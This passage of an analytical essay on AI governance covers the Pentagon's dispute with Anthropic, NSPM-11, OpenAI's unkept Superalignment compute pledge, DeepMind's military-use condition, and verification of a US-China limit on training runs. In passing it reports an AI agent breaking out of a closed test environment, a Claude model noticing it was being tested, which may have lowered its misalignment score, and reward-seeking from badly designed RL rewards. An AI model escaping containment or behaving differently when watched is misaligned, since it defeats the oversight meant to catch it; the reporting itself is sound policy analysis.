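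The pause also outlasted its stated reason. The White House finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The national cyber director's office later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In November CAISI was still publishing nothing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent head. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

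Most information about motives comes from anonymous officials, who had reason to make their rivals look petty. Bessent's concern for banks fits his department's mission, as Morton Halperin's theory would predict, but it was also reasonable for a Treasury secretary. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it could gain from being the first to see a model that finds software flaws, but that incentive doesn't prove it sought the role for this reason.

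The consequences of keeping CAISI out are easier to document. In mid-June the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, over concerns that users could get around the safeguards. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, yet it was barely involved in the decision. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence and that the decision came out of a struggle among Bessent, the White House chief of staff, business leaders and others with access to Trump.

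### Anthropic's two conditions

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department began to object around September 2025 and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put similar language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

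The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, using laws meant to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. The department then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

The department said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the department could carry out. Thayer (2026), an outside supporter of the department's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders cannot be certain an essential tool will work if the vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. The vendor could enforce its limits without going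 to court by training the next version of the model to refuse certain requests, and the department might discover this only during an operation.

Anthropic feared that its products would end up in autonomous armed drones or mass surveillance, and the word "lawful" offered little protection against either. Directive 3000.09 already allows autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Surveillance law also has gaps. An agency could buy location records for millions of phones from a data broker and have an AI model assemble them into a profile of each owner. This may well be legal, but many people would call it mass surveillance.

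If the department really had no plans for either use, the two conditions would have done little to restrict it in 2026. The fight makes more sense as a defence of its freedom to run its own operations, one of the interests in Halperin's account. Money does not explain the fight, because expelling a supplier gained the department no budget and forced it to replace a tool it was already using.

### Two courts, two answers

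Hegseth had made two designations under separate laws. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | Defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply chain law of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge suspended the designation | 8 April: the court left the designation in force |
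| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence for its actions as "slim". It also records that Trump and Hegseth had barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. According to MeriTalk, Lin left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

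The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, deferred to Hegseth's judgement. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had also stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That unpredictability is a good reason for caution about Claude, but it applies equally to the models that would replace it.

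The department's fear of interference can explain why it stopped using Claude and kept it out of contractors' military systems, but not a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, without invoking these laws. Lin's finding of retaliation better explains both the ban and the department's use of these laws.

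The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major pro-executive rulings it had overturned since 2018.

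### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

While the courts considered the case, Trump wrote the department's position into general policy. On 5 June he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security.

The rule most obviously aimed at Anthropic requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

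Responsibility for testing has also shifted towards the NSA. Under Biden, new models went to NIST for voluntary tests, although his memorandum also told the NSA to develop classified tests of their cyber abilities. NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to propose standard test methods for national security AI. These rules cover AI that the agencies use themselves, so they do not directly replace CAISI's work on models awaiting public release. But together with the executive order signed three days earlier, they give the NSA a central role in both kinds of testing.

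Under NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their people use AI. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which is narrower than Anthropic's condition because it covers only surveillance that is already illegal or unauthorised. NSPM-11 sets no limit on autonomous weapons and leaves them to a revision of Directive 3000.09. Biden's memorandum came with a published framework that listed forbidden uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 has no comparable list, though it calls for a new governance policy and a classified annex.

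Two former officials assessed the change in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on military AI policy in Biden's Pentagon, found "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect national security agencies. He noted that both memorandums hold human commanders accountable, and that officials had already expected a revision of Directive 3000.09. He worried more about whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, who had been the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the vendor rule settled who controls a system once it is in use, but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. He wanted Congress to write that limit into law.

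Critics saw a bigger change. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Horowitz is right that commanders' duties changed little, but people outside the chain of command now have fewer ways to check a military use of AI. Vendors lost the power to withdraw a system, and the civilian testing office lost influence to a Pentagon intelligence agency.

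### Did an agency defeat a president's commitment?

In the dispute with Anthropic, the department got what it wanted with the president's support. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government, issued the ban himself and later signed NSPM-11. The limits were Anthropic's contract terms, which he had never adopted as his own policy.

By late summer Anthropic was working closely with the White House, and Trump had told Axios that he no longer considered the company a national security threat, according to Gold. The Pentagon still enforced its designation. There is no sign that Trump told Hegseth to lift the ban, so the continued enforcement doesn't show that the Pentagon defied him.

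The dispute over testing is closer to internal opposition, because one set of officials used a presidential order to take work and a public voice away from another. But Trump had not promised independent testing or published results. He was reluctant to issue the order at all, and the White House removed Burns, asked for the May announcement to be deleted and helped to silence CAISI. Stephen Krasner's objection applies well here, because officials fought hard over how to carry out the president's policy but stayed within limits he had set or was content to leave vague.

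Trump got a voluntary safety pact from leading AI companies in September, with a request for "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. CAISI would be an obvious choice for the job because it has the agreements and the specialists, but it would need a permanent head and permission to attend meetings. If the pact fails for lack of monitoring, the officials who weakened CAISI will have contributed to the failure, even if they never opposed the pact.

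The Anthropic case is also weaker evidence than it may seem about how the Pentagon would treat the understanding that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen. The department refused to let a private company limit its weapons, but it could accept the same limit from its commander-in-chief without contradicting itself. However, NSPM-11 does make compliance harder to check. If a vendor discovered that the armed forces were using its model in a way the two presidents had ruled out, it could not switch the model off without the US government's approval.

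## Safety commitments inside AI companies

Governments that agree to limit AI will depend on the companies that build it, much as the test ban depended on the weapons laboratories. The leading companies have already made their own safety promises. Within each company, different divisions control the chips, the release dates and the customers, and some of them would lose out if the company kept its promises. A chief executive ought to have less trouble with division heads than a president has with the Joint Chiefs, because division heads who lose an argument cannot appeal to the Senate.

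### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, led the team with another researcher, Jan Leike. OpenAI gave them four years and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is computing power, in practice the specialised chips needed to train and run AI models.

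OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power was less exact than it sounded. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cites a source who said nobody told the team how to calculate its share. The promise might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

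The words "to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so OpenAI could keep the promise while giving safety research a shrinking share of its total. If OpenAI had 100 units that month and doubled its total every year, it would have 800 by July 2026, and the 20 it had promised would be 2.5 percent of them.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. Under the slower schedules, this did not yet breach the commitment, but OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

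### Who refused the chips

OpenAI's managers divided computing power among teams every quarter, and Superalignment's regular share was far less than it expected. Researchers could ask for extra chips during the quarter, but Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had delayed its more ambitious ideas.

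Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, and said it was folding them into its wider research arm instead of keeping them separate. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes treated this arrangement as defensible but granted that critics had reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may well have more influence on the people training the models if they work beside them, but the change also removed the one group that could complain about not getting its 20 percent of compute.

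That summer, a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company replied that the 20 percent had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. The phrase "this effort" in the announcement leaves some room for that reading, but OpenAI introduced the new team in the same sentence, and people in and around the company had generally understood the chips to be for Superalignment. Reinterpreting a promise after failing to deliver it is a common form of non-implementation.

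A shortage of chips is a weak rival explanation, because the pledge concerned chips that OpenAI had already secured. OpenAI was short of computing power in late 2023, when it paused new subscriptions to the paid version of ChatGPT because it could not keep up with demand. The shortage made the pledge harder to keep, but OpenAI still had the means to keep it.

Another possible cause is the boardroom fight of November 2023. Sutskever and three other directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips got worse after that. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its share. One source disagreed, saying the trouble had begun at the outset. If so, OpenAI was withholding the chips even while Sutskever,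 its chief scientist, was asking for them, and the fight cannot be the main cause.

In either case, the people who refused were Altman's senior managers, and there is no sign that he ordered them to release the chips. OpenAI's leaders probably announced a share they never wrote into the budget, then preferred to use the chips for something else. The product side benefited without having to overcome opposition from the chief executive.

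OpenAI's other safety staff also lost influence. Fortune (2024) reported that they had nine days to test the model GPT-4o before its launch, and that in October 2024 the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare for AI as capable as people. Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. She also recalled OpenAI disbanding Superalignment at the end of 2024, about seven months after it did, so her memory of dates may be unreliable.

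The four-year pledge ends in July 2027. OpenAI can count safety work anywhere in the company towards the 20 percent, and outsiders cannot check its calculation. In November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Any agreement of that kind would need a measure that is harder to redefine.

### The safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

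Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied the computing systems on which OpenAI trained its models. In a 2023 paper for the British government, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review by a joint Deployment Safety Board before a model's first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found and how they had dealt with them. Microsoft said the companies established these procedures in 2021 and applied them to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

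The board could withhold approval, but Microsoft's staff ran its search engine, Bing, and could give users a new model without its approval. In a June 2024 New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not have the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

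Users in India had certainly encountered a chatbot that behaved strangely. On 23 November 2022, one user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). The complaint does not show which model the chatbot was using.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied Kokotajlo's account. He said the Indian tests had not used OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023. In 2023 a spokesperson had told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". This statement is compatible with Shaw's denial, but Microsoft could have added a new model to the test two years after it began.

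Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the story, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval, was second-hand. But later reporting supports him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders. By her account, Microsoft did run the test without approval, and Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors. He also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The unapproved test probably happened, though Hagey and Kokotajlo may have relied on some of the same people.

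If it did, Microsoft's Bing staff may not have meant to defy anyone. They normally tried out features in a few markets and did not monitor the results closely. A Microsoft manager first said that the chatbot had run for a year without complaints, then acknowledged that his team had missed some. Allison's organisational model fits this behaviour well. It fits the wider launch less well, because by then OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Dixit (2023) in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, so insisting would have been awkward.

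Murati's testimony in the Musk case concerns a different failure. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing company, but she was speaking under oath. If she is right, the chief executive was evading his own company's procedure, and a subordinate who wanted to follow it was an obstacle to him.

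The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict settles little about the safety reviews because the case depended on OpenAI's duties as a charity. The judge had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

OpenAI's defenders can point to an outside law firm's finding that no safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after his return, cited the finding, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. In September 2024, OpenAI also took Altman off its safety committee and made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, the chairman (Fortune, 2024). The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's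 concerns.

### DeepMind's condition on military use

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders, led by Demis Hassabis, made the sale conditional on Google not using their technology for military purposes. Time later described the promise as also covering surveillance. Neither company has published the clause, so outsiders do not know exactly what it forbade or who could waive it.

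DeepMind built the technology, but Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organisations, dealt with the customers. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The combined unit built Gemini, Google's most advanced family of models, which Google Cloud sells. A condition that had once covered a small research laboratory would now have kept most of Google's best AI from military customers.

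Google's public limits changed as well:

| Year | Limit | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No military use of DeepMind's technology | Unpublished condition of sale |
| 2018 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms; other military work allowed | Published principles |
| 2025 | No list of forbidden uses; a general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | Revised principles |

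Google adopted its 2018 principles after thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the Maven contract lapse, but the principles left room for other defence work. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion.

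In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military access to its technology. Time reported the letter that August and quoted Google's reply that it complied with its AI principles and that Nimbus was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The reply addressed the 2018 principles but not the older, broader promise that the employees were also asking about. Google had dismissed about 50 workers in spring 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus.

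In February 2025 Google removed its list of forbidden uses. Hassabis, who had secured the 2014 condition, co-wrote the announcement defending the change. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google Cloud had a commercial interest in the change, and its contracts had been weakening the 2014 condition for years, but the public record does not show its managers pressing for the change. By 2025 the decision came from Google's leadership.

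It would now be difficult for Google to reinstate DeepMind's old condition. The Pentagon has expelled Anthropic from defence work for insisting on narrower limits, and Google would risk the same treatment.

### Promises that leaders change openly

Anthropic is a clearer example of a reversal by a company's leaders. In 2023 it published a policy that committed it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that no longer committed it to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. OpenAI had made a smaller change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

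Both companies published the new text and gave a reason for it, whereas OpenAI never announced that Superalignment would not get its promised chips. An open reversal lets other companies and governments know that the promise has changed and judge the stated reason, which in both cases was competition. It can still be a bad decision, and commercial divisions may have argued for it in private. An agreement that bound all the main developers would weaken competition as a reason, but it would not stop managers from quietly ignoring a budget.

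### What outsiders can check

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, including testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored each company on public evidence that it had kept them, using a detailed set of criteria based on the commitments. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent.

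The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study measured only what companies had disclosed, so a zero may mean that a company has poor security or that it says nothing about its security. Companies have decent reasons to withhold details that could help thieves. OpenAI's first-place score doesn't reflect whether it delivered its 20 percent pledge, because the pledge was not among the eight commitments.

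A reviewer with access to confidential material can learn more. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR thought this was probably right, but attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and little of it to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

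METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. They suggested that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than even a careful reader of the published report would think. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, and it did let METR publish an unflattering conclusion. METR's review does not show whether anyone at Anthropic had asked for better monitoring and been refused. To find that out, a reviewer would need budget requests and internal correspondence as well as technical evidence.

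### How a company differs from a state

Carter could not ignore the directors of the weapons laboratories, because senators would ask for their opinion. Leike had no equivalent of those senators. A safety team's best substitute is an ally on the board, and Superalignment had one in Sutskever until November 2023. The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of the staff sided with him, and the board could not run the company without them. Power inside an AI company therefore depends partly on who can credibly threaten to leave. A small safety team can also make that threat, but the company may be willing to lose the team.

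Historians know that the Joint Chiefs approved a hostile paper on the test ban in July 1963 and never forwarded it, because the government kept the paper and eventually declassified it. Companies have no comparable duty to open their files. OpenAI also asked departing employees to agree not to criticise it or lose their shares. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. The news site Vox exposed these terms in May 2024. Altman then said he had not known about them, and OpenAI said it would drop them. Until then, much of the evidence about the company came from people who would not give their names.

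Legislators can question a company about its safety pledges, but they have little to bargain with because the pledges do not need their votes. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, wrote to Altman and cited the whistleblowers' reports. Courts can compel testimony, and Musk's lawsuit produced sworn accounts within three years of the events, much sooner than most government archives open. But that testimony exists only because a wealthy co-founder had a grievance of his own, and the lawyers asked about safety where it helped their case.

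Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said he had kept the board from doing its job "by withholding information" and in some cases by lying, according to Fortune (2024). The directors had formal authority over him. A foreign government, or an inspector with no right to see a company's records, would find it much harder to learn what the company was doing.

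## A limit on AI training, traced from drafting to inspection

Suppose the United States and China agree to tell each other in advance about any large AI training run, and to let the other side check the declaration. Neither has to stop training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) bases its study of verification on a very similar agreement. Daley considers an exchange of warnings a weaker bargain than a cap on what AI can do, but a plausible one if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. No government has proposed this agreement, so how agencies would treat it can only be inferred from their interests and from older cases, although the relevant laws and company statements are real.

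### Setting the threshold

Developers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify the most advanced models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. American drafters would probably have started with that number.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs in training. Some used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A few days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both could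 be right, since "most" leaves room for a few much larger models. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) makes this point in response to the post's worry that the news was "really bad" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation.

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be safer. Anthropic has recommended it for American regulation since June, and the European Union's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models above it. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach it in 29 days. A run of 10²⁶ would need 100,000 such chips to finish in the same time. The lower threshold would cover more models, but monitors would have to find much smaller clusters, much as a full test ban had to cover small explosions that were hard to detect.

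Companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors, so officials choosing a threshold in November could have unknowingly set one that missed most Claude models. Carter had the same problem with his weapons laboratories. A company's research division could lawfully say nothing while the government chose a threshold that would not constrain it. McCandlish instead spoke up, saying the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. Sacks objected that it would impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. A negotiator without the companies' data would struggle to judge between them.

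### Drafting the text

The draft must also define a training run. Companies train a model in stages, first on a large body of text (pretraining) and then by rewarding it for good answers (reinforcement learning). If the draft counts each stage separately, three stages of 4 × 10²⁴ operations each fall outside the rule, although together they exceed the threshold. A product division would have reason to prefer separate counting, because competitors could learn from a declaration that a new model is coming. The division could lawfully lobby for that definition.

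Under such a limit, the Pentagon and the NSA would lose secrecy about their own training runs. Their officials could withhold support in committee until the draft suited them, without needing to defy the president. In 1968, Halperin's group needed a SALT proposal that the Joint Chiefs would accept, and the proposal it produced did not ban MIRVs.

They could also ask for an early expiry date, as opponents of Carter's test ban did. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends capping training computation for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. But developers who expect the cap to lapse on a fixed date can spend its last months preparing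 to exceed it. Developers would gain less by waiting out a duty to declare, but an agency could still postpone a sensitive run until the duty expired.

### Should the agreement count something else?

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

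Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI did say that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", when an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment in September.

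Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, so it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's older models, which 机器之心 reports, show how much that can be:

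| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse than it should be without harming the finished product, for instance by changing how training slows down at the end. The developer gives up almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for low loss.

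The third is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can train a model to pursue high scores. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the model with the weakest pretraining to 2.67 for the one with the strongest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary. The best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may explain its low score.

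He proposed combining loss with tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's.

His first objection is convincing. But a combined measure requires more judgements, and a company division or an agency could dispute each one. Outsiders can at least estimate computation from chips and electricity. A limit on computation also has a weakness. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, so the two governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and opponents would get a new chance to weaken it each time.

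### Scope and the national security exemption

The Pentagon's simplest request would be to exempt military training runs. The EU's AI Act shows how such an exemption can grow. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to exclude only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". In December 2022 the member states' governments added defence and national security in their joint position, while the European Parliament kept the exemption to military purposes. Article 2(3) of the final law, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body uses them, so a private contractor can benefit as well as an intelligence service.

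France pressed hardest for the wider exemption, with support from several other governments, according to records of ambassadors' meetings reported by the journalism group Investigate Europe in January 2025. Interior ministries and security services may well have been behind this, but the ambassadors' statements don't prove it, because ambassadors speak for whole governments.

The exemption also has a legal explanation, because the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. But in a 2020 case about French and Belgian rules on keeping phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself put a measure beyond EU law. The governments therefore had some freedom to choose a narrower exemption.

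The Act does not define national security. If an intelligence service uses facial recognition only for national security, the Act's restrictions on identifying people in public do not apply, though national law and human rights law still do. If the police also use the system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act covers it.

An American–Chinese agreement with the same wording would exempt a commercial laboratory's training run under a Pentagon contract and a Chinese company's run for the PLA. Exempting runs by purpose would also work badly with advance notice, because a developer could train a model for the military and sell a civilian version a year later, when it would be too late to declare the run beforehand. A better rule would let agencies keep a run's purpose secret but require them to declare its size and dates.

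Small choices of wording can matter as much as an explicit exemption. Before the First World War, European governments banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, and Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes this as technically allowable. A rule on training runs that use "covered chips" would encourage people to look for chips it did not cover.

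### Why checking a run can expose secrets

In Daley's design, laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint technical body compares these records with each country's list of chips and can ask to visit a site if the two do not match. Ideally, a chip would prove how much computation it had done without revealing the model or the data.

Monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could then work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even a series of bare totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The other government could store the records and analyse them later with better AI.

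The NSA and the Pentagon would lose the most secrecy, and a company's cloud division might have to reveal what its customers were doing. Officials could lawfully classify a site or refuse a visit, then tell the president, also lawfully and perhaps truthfully, that the remaining evidence could not rule out cheating. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying restricts access, restricted access leaves doubt, domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more assurance, and more assurance requires more access.

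Opponents of the test ban raised the problem of muffled explosions, a real method of cheating, though nobody could settle how useful it would be in practice. Opponents of a limit on AI training could similarly ask how small a secret run the monitors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and whether they could add up the computing in a run split among several companies. These are all fair questions, but someone who wanted no agreement could keep raising new ones.

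Opponents have a better argument than they had in 1963, because a country may need only one secret training run to gain an advantage. The finished model can then be copied. If monitors catch 90 percent of secret runs, each independently of the others, the country has a one-in-ten chance of hiding one run, compared with one in a thousand if it needs to hide three (0.1³). Monitors also have to detect a run before it ends if detection is to serve as a warning.

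Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors missed secret facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker thinks secrecy would be manageable for AI if engineers first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing data and governments started with a limited system they could expand.

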